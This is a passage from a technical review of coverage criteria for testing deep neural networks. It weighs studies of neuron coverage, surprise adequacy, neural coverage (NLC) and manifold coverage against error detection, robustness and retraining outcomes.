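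Keeping the number of images at 100 improves on DeepGauge's experiment, which doubled the size of its suites by adding adversarial images. Usman and colleagues also kept the size fixed when they replaced growing shares of 1,000 clean digits with adversarial ones, and some coverage metrics didn't change at all. But experiments with a fixed suite size can't show whether coverage would help a tester decide when to stop adding tests, which is one purpose of a coverage criterion.

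#### What counts as a defect

Both supporters and critics of neuron coverage have mostly used adversarial examples as defects. If these occur in every region, as Li and colleagues found, then attack success is a poor way to judge whether tests have reached new behaviour, because a method can succeed whether it explores widely or stays in one place. This weakens both the early evidence for coverage and the evidence against it.

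DeepXplore's developers had already objected that variants of one failure can inflate raw error counts. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) calls comparisons of such counts "highly misleading" and groups mispredictions that probably share a cause. Harel-Canada and colleagues didn't group their errors, so we don't know whether the suites with higher coverage exposed a wider range of weaknesses.

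Output impartiality conflicts with defect detection, so it doesn't fill this gap. Each suite starts with the same number of images per class, so the score stays near 1 if an attack fails completely and can easily fall if it succeeds. For FCNet10 under the Carlini–Wagner attack, coverage could hardly correlate positively with both attack success and impartiality. Its correlations at the four thresholds are −0.67, 0.76, 0.75 and 0.04 with attack success, and 0.77, −0.70, −0.76 and −0.02 with impartiality.

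### The same dispute in ordinary software

Harel-Canada and colleagues compare their result with a finding about code coverage in *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness* (Inozemtseva and Holmes, 2014). Inozemtseva and Holmes assembled 31,000 test suites by drawing at random from the tests that developers had written for five large Java programs. The suites came in fixed sizes, from 3 to 3,000 tests. To measure effectiveness, they used a tool to make thousands of small changes to each program, such as reversing a condition, and counted how many of these *mutants* each suite detected.

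When Inozemtseva and Holmes ignored the number of tests, coverage and the share of mutants detected rose together, with rank correlations between 0.79 and 0.95. When they compared only suites of the same size, the correlations dropped. They fell from between 0.80 and 0.85 to almost zero for Joda Time, a date and time library, and from 0.94 to between 0.46 and 0.85, which is still useful, for Apache POI, which handles Microsoft documents. Inozemtseva and Holmes conclude that low coverage can reveal under-tested code but that a fixed coverage level is a poor target.

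Most of the low correlations came from the study's second measure of effectiveness, which is the number of mutants a suite detects divided by the number in the code it runs. In the paper's example, suite A covers 50% of a program and detects 80% of the mutants in that code, while suite B covers 60% and detects 70% of the mutants in the code it covers. Suite A scores higher, but if the mutants are evenly spread, it detects only 40% of all mutants and suite B detects 42%. The measure shows how thoroughly a suite checks the code it reaches, but leaves out the benefit of reaching more code, which is the main reason to want coverage.

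Stricter criteria gave little extra information. The suites ranked in nearly the same order under statement coverage, decision coverage and *modified condition coverage*, a relative of MC/DC that requires every combination of conditions. Inozemtseva and Holmes suggest that aviation's MC/DC requirement may therefore raise costs without improving quality. Their data provide little evidence either way, because even the developers' full test suites reached only 9% to 70% modified condition coverage, while the aviation standard requires complete MC/DC coverage. Some earlier studies had found that coverage began to matter only at very high levels.

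At the same conference, Rahul Gopinath and his co-authors reported a more favourable result in *Code coverage for suite evaluation by developers* (2014). They compared suites across many open-source projects instead of drawing many suites from one project, because developers usually have a single suite to evaluate. Statement coverage best predicted how many mutants a suite would detect, and adding the number of tests didn't improve the prediction. A reply to the other paper, *Should We Use Mutation Score Instead of Coverage* (2015), stresses that its main result was a strong relation between raw coverage and mutation score.

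Holmes and Gopinath later co-wrote *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set* (Chen, Gopinath and colleagues, 2020), which argues that researchers should not control for suite size by drawing random suites of equal size. Developers write tests to exercise a feature or catch a known bug, not to reach a set number, so coverage and size grow together. The two are so closely linked that holding size fixed necessarily weakens the correlation between coverage and fault detection. The drop therefore doesn't prove that size explained the original correlation.

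Chen and colleagues also point out a statistical trap. If the outcome is whether a suite detects one particular fault, the correlation with a normally distributed quantity such as coverage can't reach 1. If p is the probability of detecting the fault, the highest possible correlation is

$$r_{\max}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi p(1-p)}}\exp\!\left(-\tfrac12 z_{1-p}^2\right)$$

where z is the point that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability p. The limit is about 0.8 when p is 0.5 and 0.58 when p is 0.1 or 0.9. For one real fault, 23 of 6,068 available tests detect it, and a random tenth of the tests includes at least one of them 91% of the time. Even a perfect relationship would then produce a correlation of only 0.56.

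This second argument applies mainly to studies of individual faults. Inozemtseva and Holmes measured the share of mutants detected, which isn't a yes-or-no outcome, and used rank correlations. The argument about size does apply to their study, because they randomly selected suites of a fixed size.

Neither argument gives much support to neuron coverage. Fixing the suite size is more reasonable for networks than for programs, because the number of images is a realistic limit when people have to label them, and many image test sets are samples from a larger collection. Harel-Canada and colleagues also generated their suites with a coverage target, rather than drawing them at random and then looking for differences in coverage. Chen and colleagues accept this design as valid in principle. A related statistical problem remains, because about 23% of the suites had an attack success rate of 100%,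 which can hide differences between them.

### A defence of neuron coverage

The best argument for code coverage is that tests can't find a bug in a line they never run. A similar argument supports neuron coverage when the threshold is zero. While a ReLU neuron is off, its outgoing weights have no effect. If no test turns the neuron on, those weights could have any value without changing any test result.

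In the toy network from the earlier sections, neuron n₂₃ is off for the input (0.1, 0), so changing the weight of its connection to n₃₃ from 9 to −900 would not affect the test. For the input (0, 1), n₂₃ is on, and the same change would move n₃₃ from 8 to −901. Low coverage can therefore be a sign that part of a network has not influenced any test result so far.

Neuron coverage also has the formal properties this use requires. Adding a test never lowers it, and the order of the tests doesn't affect it. Humbatova, Jahangirova and colleagues (2026) list both properties among the core principles of coverage criteria, in a critique of a newer criterion that departs from them.

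In practice, the warning is much less useful for neural networks than for code. It holds only at a threshold of zero, because a neuron with an output of 0.5 affects the result even if the threshold for counting it as covered is 0.75. At zero, 100 ordinary images often cover nearly all the neurons, so the warning applies to very few. In a convolutional layer, neurons at different positions share their weights, so tests can exercise an uncovered neuron's weights at another position. Unlike an unexecuted line of code, an uncovered neuron also doesn't show which situation the tests are missing. Harel-Canada and colleagues cite visualisations in which a single neuron responds to cats, foxes and cars.

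A defender of neuron coverage can also argue that it is meant to produce variety, so attack success is the wrong way to judge it. In the testRNN experiment on digits, aiming for coverage spread the errors over more starting images, which gives this argument some support. However, testRNN's criteria concern memory states in recurrent networks rather than neuron coverage.

This defence explains why the attack results can't rule out a benefit, but it isn't evidence of one. Harel-Canada and colleagues say they "do not claim that NC is useless" and describe their finding as a lack of correlation. They warn against using neuron coverage as the sole target, and the fall in attack success from 65% to 35%, together with the less natural images, is enough to justify that warning. Evidence that coverage is worth targeting despite these drawbacks would have to show that a generator using it finds more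 distinct causes of error on realistic inputs than an equally strong search without it, from the same number of tests.

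## Does the finding extend to other criteria and other measures of quality?

The evidence against neuron coverage so far mostly concerns one use of it, which is finding errors in a network that stays fixed. Researchers have expected more from coverage than that, and the literature often merges three claims:

- Of two test suites of the same size for one network, the suite with higher coverage exposes more errors.
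- Of two networks run on the same tests, the network with higher coverage is more robust, so that fooling it takes a larger change to the input.
- Retraining a network on tests with high coverage improves it more than retraining it on tests with low coverage.

Any of these could be true without the others. For instance, a suite might expose hundreds of errors on images that no camera would produce, and retraining on those images might not improve accuracy on ordinary photographs. In their 2025 survey of coverage-guided testing, Guo and colleagues still list the link between structural coverage and the aims of testing as an open challenge.

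### Test suites of equal size

Ming Yan, Junjie Chen and their co-authors compared seven criteria on nine networks in *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective*, which first appeared in 2020. Six of the networks classify images, two steer a car and one recognises spoken commands. For each network, they altered the test inputs with one to four methods and drew 500 random, equal-sized test sets, each mixing original and altered inputs. They then computed the rank correlation between a set's coverage and its share of altered inputs. Altered inputs cause far more errors than originals, so a useful criterion should show a clear positive correlation.

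Five of the criteria are structural, namely neuron coverage and four of DeepGauge's. The other two are forms of *surprise coverage*, which measures how many different degrees of unlikeness to the training data the tests reach. One form estimates how improbable a test's activations are, and the other measures their distance from the activations of training inputs. The table counts the correlations of 0.40 or more in either direction, for sets of 1,000 inputs. (The distance-based form doesn't work for steering networks, so it has fewer results.)

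| Criterion | 0.40 or higher | −0.40 or lower | Results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage | 0 | 2 | 29 |
| Top-k neuron coverage | 2 | 8 | 29 |
| k-multisection coverage | 1 | 7 | 29 |
| Neuron boundary coverage | 3 | 1 | 29 |
| Strong neuron activation coverage | 5 | 1 | 29 |
| Surprise coverage, likelihood-based | 13 | 0 | 29 |
| Surprise coverage, distance-based | 5 | 5 | 25 |

Neuron coverage never reached a moderate positive correlation, and two of the DeepGauge criteria had negative correlations more often than positive ones. Strong activation coverage performed best among the structural criteria, but its correlation varied with the attack. On ResNet-20, a CIFAR-10 network, the correlation was 0.72 for images altered with FGSM and between 0.06 and 0.14 for the other three attacks. Those three are designed to keep the change to the image small and FGSM isn't, so the criterion may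 be reflecting the size of the change.

The kind of alteration can reverse the sign of the correlation. On a steering network called Dave, strong activation coverage had a correlation of 0.53 when the team blocked out parts of the image and −0.65 when they changed the lighting. A washed-out or darkened road may activate fewer neurons. Two testers who each tried a different one of these alterations would have drawn opposite conclusions about the criterion.

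Likelihood-based surprise coverage looks much better in the table, but it needs an upper limit on surprise, above which it ignores inputs as irrelevant, and nobody has a rule for choosing that limit. Lowering it to exclude the most surprising tenth of the inputs reduced the correlation for FGSM images from 0.91 to 0.08 on LeNet-5 and from 0.71 to −0.86 on ResNet-20.

These results all concern artificially altered inputs. The team also drew sets of only original inputs and correlated coverage with the network's error rate on each set. About 74% of these correlations were not significant, and the rest were weak, with none above 0.20. Likelihood-based surprise coverage lost its advantage, with correlations between −0.21 and 0.12. The team attributes these results to the small number of errors that networks make on natural inputs. That can't explain the results for the two ImageNet networks,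 which misclassify about a third of their test images. A better reason for caution, which also applied to Zenan Li and co-authors' comparison, is that error rates in random sets differ mostly by chance, leaving little for coverage to predict.

The revised version of the paper, published in a journal in 2024, is more favourable to coverage. It uses three measures of effectiveness and concludes that structural and non-structural coverage complement each other. The 2020 figures suggest that the better measure could depend on the network. With FGSM images, neuron coverage had a correlation of 0.13 on LeNet-5 and 0.34 on VGG-19, while likelihood-based surprise coverage had 0.91 and 0.17. But to benefit from having both measures, a tester must know in advance which to trust on a given network, and the researchers calculated these correlations from inputs whose status they already knew.

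The criteria also perform poorly when test quality is measured by distinct faults instead of wrong answers. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* reports correlations between coverage and faults for 210 combinations of six network and dataset pairs, seven criteria and five suite sizes. The criteria again included neuron coverage, DeepGauge's measures and both forms of surprise coverage. Significant positive correlations were rare, and no criterion showed them consistently across networks, datasets and suite sizes.

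This seems to conflict with the 13 good results for surprise coverage in the table above. The results probably differ because the two studies tested for different things. A measure of how much an input differs from the training data is well suited to picking out adversarial images, which often differ from that data, but there is no obvious reason why it would distinguish one cause of error from another.

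*Evaluating the effectiveness of neuron coverage metrics* (2025) reports a more positive result for a different outcome, how comprehensive a test set is (how many kinds of input it covers). It concludes from a correlation analysis that some of the metrics are useful measures of this, although a second analysis found them "not robust enough". DeepXplore's comparison of digit pairs had already suggested that coverage responds to the variety of inputs, which is compatible with coverage's poor record at finding errors.

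### Networks run on the same tests

Dong, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, compared networks instead of test suites. They trained 14 networks on MNIST and 11 on CIFAR-10, from the LeNet, VGG, ResNet and GoogLeNet families. They attacked each network with three methods and retrained it separately on the results of each attack, producing 100 networks including the originals. The work took more than 6,100 GPU hours.

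Robustness was measured in two ways. The *CLEVER score* estimates, for a given image, a distance within which no change can alter the label, so a higher score means a more robust network. The other measure is the Lipschitz constant of the whole network, calculated for simple architectures by multiplying the constants of the layers. This product is only an upper bound on how steeply the output can change, and it probably reflects a network's depth as much as its robustness.

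To relate these measures to coverage, they used Kendall's rank correlation. Take every possible pair of networks, and let C be the number of pairs in which the network with higher coverage also has the higher robustness score, and D the number in which it has the lower one. For n networks without ties,

$$\tau=\frac{C-D}{n(n-1)/2}$$

Neuron coverage correlated negatively with the CLEVER scores (−0.16 to −0.29) and had no significant correlation with the Lipschitz constant. At −0.29, the network with higher coverage is the more robust one in about 35% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. On MNIST, no other criterion correlated significantly with either robustness measure. On CIFAR-10, k-multisection coverage, top-k coverage and likelihood-based surprise correlated negatively with the CLEVER score, and strong activation coverage was the only criterion with a positive correlation, which was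 weak.

Coverage doesn't identify the more robust network, at least among these networks, and the study's design makes it hard to conclude more than that. Dong and colleagues ran every network for a dataset on the same standard test set, so any difference in coverage came from the networks, not from how thorough the tests were. They were therefore testing whether networks in which a fixed set of images activates more neurons are harder to fool, and it is not obvious why they should be.

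Architecture alone can change coverage substantially. In *Towards Understanding Deep Learning Model in Image Recognition via Coverage Test*, Li, Mao and colleagues (2025) ran standard test sets through ten networks of different depths. With a threshold of 0.75, neuron coverage rose from 24% to 67% as the LeNet networks grew from five layers to seven. In the ResNet family, it fell from 75% to 59% between 21 layers and 54. A correlation across several families mixes such effects, and Dong and colleagues' results did vary by family, with GoogLeNet networks often showing the opposite pattern to LeNet and VGG.

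Their experiment also does not address Sun and colleagues' proposal to judge a network by both its coverage and its adversarial share, a rule whose result depends mostly on the adversarial share.

*DeepHunter* (2018) takes a similar approach, using a tool that mutates inputs with coverage as feedback. The tool's developers took three versions of each of several digit and photograph classifiers, generated tests using one version, and measured the accuracy of the other two on these tests. Ranking the two networks by this accuracy largely matched their known quality, which is useful for choosing between networks. Some coverage criteria led to more revealing tests than others. Because the ranking was based on accuracy, the experiment supports DeepHunter as a source of hard tests but provides little evidence about coverage as a score.

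### Retraining on the tests

Fixing a bug that a test exposes improves ordinary software, but retraining a neural network may not improve it. Dong and colleagues point out that a retrained network may differ considerably from the original, almost as if it were a new one, so it can lose abilities as well as gain them.

They checked whether the attacks that added most to coverage also produced the most robust retrained networks. For each of the 25 original networks and three attacks, they compared the change in coverage after adding the adversarial images to the test set with the change in robustness after retraining. They found no correlation for any criterion, with one exception. On CIFAR-10, a larger change in top-k coverage went with a smaller gain in the CLEVER score. (The paper describes the change as the original coverage minus the new one. Taken literally, that would reverse the sign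 of this result, but it is probably a slip in the wording.)

On CIFAR-10, retrained networks that better preserved the original network's performance tended to be more robust. The correlation was moderate for two of the measures of preserved performance. These measures require far less computation than a CLEVER score, which took 12 GPU hours for one GoogLeNet network.

The absence of a correlation with coverage is weaker evidence than it looks. There were only 42 data points for MNIST and 33 for CIFAR-10, so a Kendall correlation has to exceed roughly 0.2 to count as significant. The points were also not independent, because each original network supplied three of them. The retraining sets differed in more than coverage, since Dong and colleagues kept only the adversarial images that succeeded, and the success rate ranged from 25% for one attack on VGG networks to 94% for another on LeNet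 networks. A direct test would retrain copies of one network on the same number of images of the same kind, with one set chosen to raise coverage and the other to leave it unchanged.

Other studies compared whole methods of generating tests. In 2020, Shenao Yan and co-authors (not connected with Ming Yan's test-suite study) found a coverage-driven method less effective than a gradient-based attack, both at uncovering defects and at making networks more robust through retraining. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) repeated their experiments and extended them to a larger network, higher-resolution images and more generation methods. It also changed the retraining procedure to resemble practical development more closely, and still reached the same main conclusion.

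The replication did not support one of the original explanations. Shenao Yan and co-authors had noticed that retraining on gradient-based adversarial examples failed to repair the defects that the coverage-driven method had found. They attributed this to gradient attacks using only smooth changes, whose effect on the output can be calculated by differentiation, while the coverage-driven method could also use other changes. The replication restricted the coverage-driven method to smooth changes as well, and retraining still didn't repair the defects.

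This is probably the best argument for coverage-driven tools to come out of either study. A method can find fewer errors than a gradient attack and still be worth running if it finds errors that the standard defence leaves in place. But the coverage target may not be why it finds them. If a generator that applied the same alterations at random found the same errors, the lesson would be to use more kinds of alteration. Likewise, finding fewer errors than a gradient attack doesn't prove that coverage contributes nothing, because the attack has the advantage of using the gradient to choose how to change the input.

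### Which criteria have outsiders tested?

The studies often measure neuron coverage and the DeepGauge family of criteria, but rarely measure MC/DC-style criteria.

| Study | Criteria | Outcome measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zenan Li and co-authors, 2019 | Structural criteria | Errors on natural inputs | No correlation |
| Harel-Canada and colleagues | Neuron coverage | Attack success, naturalness, spread of outputs | No reliable link with attack success; less natural images |
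| Dong and colleagues | Neuron coverage, DeepGauge, surprise | Robustness, before and after retraining | Little or no correlation |
| Shenao Yan and co-authors, 2020, and the 2022 replication | Neuron coverage metrics, as targets | Defects found, robustness after retraining | Less effective than gradient attacks |
| Ming Yan and colleagues, main experiment | Neuron coverage, DeepGauge, surprise | Share of altered or misclassified inputs | Mostly weak for structural criteria; mixed for surprise |
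| Ming Yan and colleagues, side experiment | SS coverage | Share of altered inputs | Correlation of −0.54 |
| *Black-Box Testing* | Neuron coverage, DeepGauge, surprise | Number of distinct faults | Rarely a significant positive correlation |
| *DeepHunter* | Several criteria, as feedback | Ranking of two networks | Largely correct |
| *Evaluating the effectiveness* | Neuron coverage metrics | Comprehensiveness of test sets | Some useful, but not robust enough |
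| Wenkai Li and colleagues | Neuron coverage, DeepGauge, SS, SV, VS, VV | None; effect of depth and number of images | SS and SV rise with the number of images |

#### SS coverage and its variants

The correlation of −0.54 is the only result in the table that relates an MC/DC-style criterion to errors. Ming Yan and colleagues left SS coverage out of their main experiment because it takes too much computation. Their small side experiment used one attack, the Carlini–Wagner method, and sets of 1,000 images.

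Random sets are an odd place to look for SS coverage, though, because it depends mostly on near-copies. In this experiment, the most likely near-copies are an original image and its own altered version. If a fraction r of each set consists of altered images, and both kinds come at random from pools of 10,000, a set will contain on average

$$\frac{1000\,r\times 1000\,(1-r)}{10{,}000}=100\,r(1-r)$$

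such couples. That is 25 when half the images are altered, and fewer for any other mixture. SS coverage may therefore have risen or fallen with r for reasons unconnected with how many errors the set exposes. This calculation is not in the paper, and it doesn't prove that the couples caused the negative correlation. But I think it is enough to stop anyone from treating −0.54 as a general verdict. The experiment also has no bearing on DeepConcolic's use of the criterion, where a solver makes the near-copies on purpose.

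Wenkai Li and colleagues measured all four MC/DC-style criteria on three LeNet digit classifiers. The table shows how coverage changed when the number of images grew from 100 to 6,400.

| Network | SS | SV | VS | VV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 layers | 1.9% → 5.8% | 21.2% → 63.5% | 7.7% → 23.1% | 100% → 100% |
| 6 layers | 14.4% → 35.7% | 8.2% → 30.3% | 54.0% → 56.8% | 66.9% → 67.4% |
| 7 layers | 1.9% → 11.9% | 1.3% → 8.6% | 13.0% → 15.3% | 14.9% → 15.7% |

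The paper doesn't count errors or measure robustness, so it can't answer its own question of whether these criteria are "effective in networks". It does provide outside evidence that SS coverage depends on the number of images, which supports the suspicion that size explains at least part of the rise in SS coverage that Sun and colleagues saw as they added digits to a test set. VV coverage has the opposite weakness, in that it barely rises as images are added. On the smallest network, 100 ordinary images already covered every pair, and on the other two, 6,300 more images added less than one percentage point.

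Wenkai Li and colleagues also report higher SS coverage than Usman and colleagues, who measured 0% on 800 digit images. With the same number of images, Li and colleagues report 4.8%, 28.2% and 6.6% on their three networks. Usman and colleagues applied the criterion to groups of neurons that all have to switch together, which is much less likely to happen by chance. An SS figure therefore needs to be reported with the unit it was measured on, the network and the number of images.

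The only results on errors for SV, VS and VV coverage come from the group that invented these criteria. None of the negative evidence concerns these three criteria, and little of it concerns SS. None of these studies repeated the solver-based test generation for them and compared it with an equally strong search that ignores neuron pairs.

#### The LSTM criteria

None of the studies in the table measured testRNN's criteria or DeepStellar's. The closest is Ming Yan and colleagues' experiment with a recurrent speech network, in which the share of altered recordings had a correlation of −0.79 with neuron coverage and −0.96 with top-k coverage. These are among the worst results in the study, and they are consistent with the complaint that criteria made for feedforward networks suit recurrent ones badly. They are not evidence about criteria that track a network's memory from step to step, and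 the team mentions DeepStellar's state coverage only as a subject for future work.

The remaining comparisons are with rival tools, and the developers of testRNN and RNN-Test each reported that their own tool performed better. The most informative result is still testRNN's comparison with its own random generator, which no outside group has checked in the studies above.

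## Do newer coverage criteria do better?

Neuron coverage and most related early criteria count events in single neurons or pairs of neurons. Newer criteria measure how far the tests lie from the training data, how the outputs of a whole layer spread out, or how much of the input space the tests reach. They correct weaknesses in the older criteria. It is less clear whether they help testers find more errors, because most experiments on them have again used adversarial examples, or test suites whose relative quality the researchers assumed.

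### Distance from the training data

Jinhan Kim, Robert Feldt and Shin Yoo introduced *surprise adequacy* in 2019 to measure how unusual an input is for a network. It compares the input's *activation trace*, the list of neuron outputs in a chosen layer, with the traces of the training data. One version estimates how densely the training traces lie around the new one, so an input whose trace has few others nearby counts as surprising.

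Another version, for classifiers, uses distances. Suppose the network labels an input x as a 7. Let x_a be the training image of a 7 whose trace is closest to that of x, and let x_b be the training image of any other digit whose trace is closest to that of x_a. With α(x) for the trace of x, the surprise is

$$\text{DSA}(x)=\frac{\|\alpha(x)-\alpha(x_a)\|}{\|\alpha(x_a)-\alpha(x_b)\|}$$

If x lies 2 units from the nearest 7, and that 7 lies 4 units from the nearest example of another digit, the surprise is 2/4 = 0.5. If x were 6 units away, it would be 1.5. A later version replaces the ratio with the Mahalanobis distance, which the Kalman filter in the vehicle tracker also uses to accept or reject detections.

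Surprise has no upper limit, so turning it into a coverage figure takes another step. The tester chooses a maximum U and divides the range from 0 to U into m equal buckets. *Surprise coverage* is then

$$\text{SC}(T)=\frac{|\{\text{buckets that contain the surprise of some } x\in T\}|}{m}$$

With U = 2 and four equal buckets, tests with surprises of 0.2, 0.3, 0.7 and 1.6 fall into three of the buckets, so coverage is 75%. A test with a surprise of 2.5 would not raise coverage because it exceeds U.

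A bucket records how far a test lies from the training data, but not in which direction. A smudged 3 and a tilted 8 that both score 1.2 fill the same bucket, even if they expose different weaknesses. Yuan, Pang and Wang (2021), in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing*, therefore argue that surprise coverage measures dissimilarity rather than diversity. They ran a ResNet50 network on the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, then on 10,000 noisy copies of just 100 of them. The real images filled 146 new buckets of distance-based surprise and the copies filled 307. In another experiment, 1,000 test images with adversarial changes too weak to alter any label filled 463, more than three times as many as the real images, without revealing any new errors.

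The result also depends heavily on U, as the reversed correlation in Ming Yan and colleagues' study showed. The distance-based version is slow because it searches the training data again for every test. Yuan and colleagues needed more than 12 hours to measure one test suite on ImageNet, which has about a million training images.

### The spread of a layer's outputs

Yuan and colleagues object to treating each neuron as a separate unit, as a statement is in a program. Neurons in a layer respond to the same input, and their outputs often rise and fall together. DeepConcolic's Bayesian-network extension had already moved from neurons to features of a whole layer. Yuan and colleagues go further and set out eight requirements for any coverage criterion. It should

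1. describe a neuron's output as a continuous value, without cutting it into "on" and "off" or into sections;
2. take account of correlations between neurons;
3. analyse how the outputs of a layer are distributed;
4. consider where those outputs are dense and where they are sparse;
5. be able to use knowledge from the training data;
6. run as matrix operations, which graphics processors handle quickly;
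7. allow a cheap update when a new test arrives;
8. need no thresholds or other settings from the tester.

Their own criterion, *neural coverage* (NLC), meets all eight requirements, none of which concerns errors, while each of the twelve older criteria in their comparison fails at least one. NLC's result is unsurprising, since the first four requirements match the four properties they built it to capture.

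NLC uses *covariance*, which is positive when two neurons' outputs rise and fall together, negative when one rises as the other falls, and zero when they have no linear relationship. The covariance of a neuron with itself is its variance, a measure of how widely its output spreads. With o_i for the output of neuron i, E for the average over the tests, and m_l for the number of neurons in layer l,

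$$\varsigma_{ij}=\mathbb{E}\big[(o_i-\mathbb{E}[o_i])(o_j-\mathbb{E}[o_j])\big],\qquad \text{NLC}=\sum_{l}\frac{1}{m_l^2}\sum_{i=1}^{m_l}\sum_{j=1}^{m_l}|\varsigma_{ij}|$$

To evaluate it, Yuan and colleagues ranked three test suites in advance, with the real test images first, a very large suite of noisy copies of 100 images second, and a smaller suite of such copies last. NLC reproduced this order on all six image classifiers and on an LSTM that classifies film reviews. On ResNet50 with CIFAR-10, the three suites added 1.03, 0.47 and 0.05 to the training data's score. Most older criteria increased more for the copies than for the real images. For example, k-multisection coverage with 100 sections rose by 8.5% for the real images but by 28.4% and 27.0% for the two suites of copies.

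They also used NLC to guide a program that blurs, rotates or otherwise alters images, and reported finding more errors than with random alteration or any other criterion they tried. The comparison with random alteration isn't quite fair. In the published algorithm, the guided program tries up to 50 alterations of an image until one raises coverage, while the random program keeps the first one it makes. But the random program ignored the limit on how far an image may change, which should have helped it.

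### When a new test lowers the score

NLC was presented at the International Conference on Software Engineering in 2023. The same conference later published a critique of it, *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026). Two of the critics, Jinhan Kim and Shin Yoo, had invented surprise adequacy, a rival measure, but the paper's main objections are easy to check by hand.

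The most serious is that adding a test can lower the score. A coverage figure is supposed to record what the tests have reached, and a further test can't undo that. Suppose that a neuron outputs 10 on one test and −10 on another, which gives a variance of 100. Adding two tests with outputs of 5 and −5 lowers the variance to 62.5. The larger suite still exercises everything it did before, and one of the new tests may even have exposed an error, yet the tester could raise the score by deleting the new tests.

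NLC's covariance terms can also give a higher score to a suite that shows less of what a layer can do. In an example that is in neither paper, a layer has two neurons and a suite has two tests, with outputs (1, 1) and (−1, −1). The neurons always move together, and both variances and the covariance are 1, so the layer scores (1 + 1 + 1 + 1)/4 = 1. Adding tests with outputs (1, −1) and (−1, 1) covers all four combinations of high and low, but the covariance drops to zero and the score drops to 0.5.

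Yuan and colleagues knew that variance can fall and proposed ignoring any test that would lower the score. The result then depends on the order of the tests. If the tests with outputs of 10 and −10 come first, the score reaches 100 and the other two are ignored. If the tests with outputs of 5 and −5 come first, the score goes from 25 to 62.5 and stays there. Kim and colleagues shuffled two standard test sets 20 times each and found that the highest and lowest scores differed by 0.8% to 4.2% on CIFAR-10 and by 7.5% to 10.4% on ImageNet. These gaps are small compared with those in the NLC paper's experiment, where the real images always scored more than twice as much as the copies. But a tester comparing two reasonable test suites may be looking for a difference as small as these.

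NLC also has no maximum, so testers can't use it to judge what share of the work is done or when to stop. It is meant to represent every layer, but the last layer accounted for more than 89% of the total on every network that Kim and colleagues examined, because that layer's outputs vary most. They suggest reporting each layer separately.

Kim and colleagues propose the *determinant* of the table of covariances as a better summary of a layer, because it measures the volume that the outputs occupy. In the two-neuron example, the determinant is 0 for the suite of two tests and 1 for the suite of four, which ranks them correctly. One practical drawback, which the critique doesn't mention, is that the determinant is zero whenever any neuron's output never varies, or when there are no more tests than neurons, so on a large layer it may often be zero. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that using the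 determinant would not fix NLC's other faults.

#### A disputed ranking

Kim and colleagues also question the ranking of test suites that NLC was supposed to reproduce. Noisy copies of an image may look alike to a person but still produce different internal states in a network, so whether they count as diverse depends on whether diversity is judged by appearance or by internal states. To support this, the team compared the average distribution of neuron outputs across test suites. The distribution for noisy copies of 100 randomly chosen images was very close to that of the full test set. The difference was about 200 times smaller than when all 100 images came from a single cluster of similar images.

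This shows that a small random sample can match the average behaviour of a large test set, but not that the sample is as diverse. Repeating 100 typical images many times would also give nearly the same average, but would miss most of the rare cases.

Another of Yuan and colleagues' rankings puts ordinary test images above images with adversarial changes too weak to alter the label. Kim and colleagues argue that the altered images are useful because they lie near the point where the network changes its answer, so later retraining could change its answer on them. They generated 101 *mutants*, versions of a network with deliberately introduced faults. The ordinary images exposed 44 of them and the altered images 46. That difference is too small to favor the altered images, but the result makes it hard to call them worthless. As described, however, Kim and colleagues' experiment altered the whole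 test set, while Yuan and colleagues altered only a tenth of it and based their ranking partly on that difference in size.

NLC's success in its main experiment therefore means that large numbers of noisy copies don't inflate its score, which is useful, but not that a suite with a higher NLC finds more errors. The critique recommends judging criteria by how they respond to real or deliberately introduced faults, or by adding tests to a suite step by step, so that each version contains the one before and the ranking is beyond dispute.

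### Covering the inputs instead of the network

All the criteria so far depend on a network's internal structure, so they can give different scores to networks that perform equally well. A criterion that ignores the structure avoids this problem. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks*, by Byun, Rayadurgam and Heimdahl, gives the example of two equally good networks, one with sigmoid neurons, whose outputs are always positive, and one with tanh neurons, whose outputs can be negative. With a threshold of zero, a single image gives the first network full neuron coverage but the second much lower coverage. Developers may also retrain a network hundreds of times, and they have to measure coverage again for each new version.

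Their alternative, *manifold combination coverage*, begins with a second network, a *variational autoencoder*. It learns to compress each image into a few numbers and to rebuild the image from them. If q(x) is the list of d numbers for image x, and ρ divides the range of each number into k intervals that hold equal shares of the training data, then

$$\text{MCC}(T)=\frac{|\{\rho(q(x)) : x\in T\}|}{k^{d}}$$

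Two numbers with ten intervals each form a grid of 100 cells. In the paper's example, 45 handwritten digits cover 34 of them, since similar digits share a cell. The tester can pick an empty cell and use the autoencoder to generate an image for it. In the example, some of these images show 2s and 6s, which the researchers had left out on purpose, and one shows a 0 in a style the suite lacked.

The main experiments used seven numbers with five or six intervals each, which gives 78,125 or 279,936 cells. A suite of 10,000 tests can cover at most 12.8% or 3.6% of them, so the percentage is useful for comparing suites but not as a target.

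#### Which rule catches the most failures?

Byun and colleagues compared manifold coverage with surprise coverage and three structural criteria on nine networks that classified digits, classified CIFAR-10 photographs or predicted steering angles. They collected large pools of new images rather than attacking the networks, with 90,500 images for the digits, 88,000 for the photographs and 55,262 for steering. The first two pools included images corrupted artificially, for instance by adding noise or changing the brightness. The steering images came from separate drives. For each criterion, a program went through the pool in a fixed random order and kept an image only if it raised coverage, up to 10,000 images.

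They also tried ranking the images by the network's own uncertainty, without any coverage criterion. For a classifier that gives probability p_c to class c, the uncertainty is

$$-\sum_{c}p_c\log p_c$$

which is 0.69 if two classes have 50% each and 0.06 if one has 99%. For steering, they measured how much the answer varied when parts of the network were switched off at random.

| Selection rule | Digits | Photographs | Steering |
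|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 11.0–11.5% | about 11% | 16.0–17.4% |
| Surprise coverage (distance-based, fewer buckets) | 20.7–26.6% | 10.9–17.8% | not run |
| Manifold coverage (six intervals) | 7.1–7.7% | 11.2–11.6% | 40.0–65.0% |
| k-multisection coverage (20 sections) | 3.8–10.7% | 7.3–10.1% | 16.6–25.1% |
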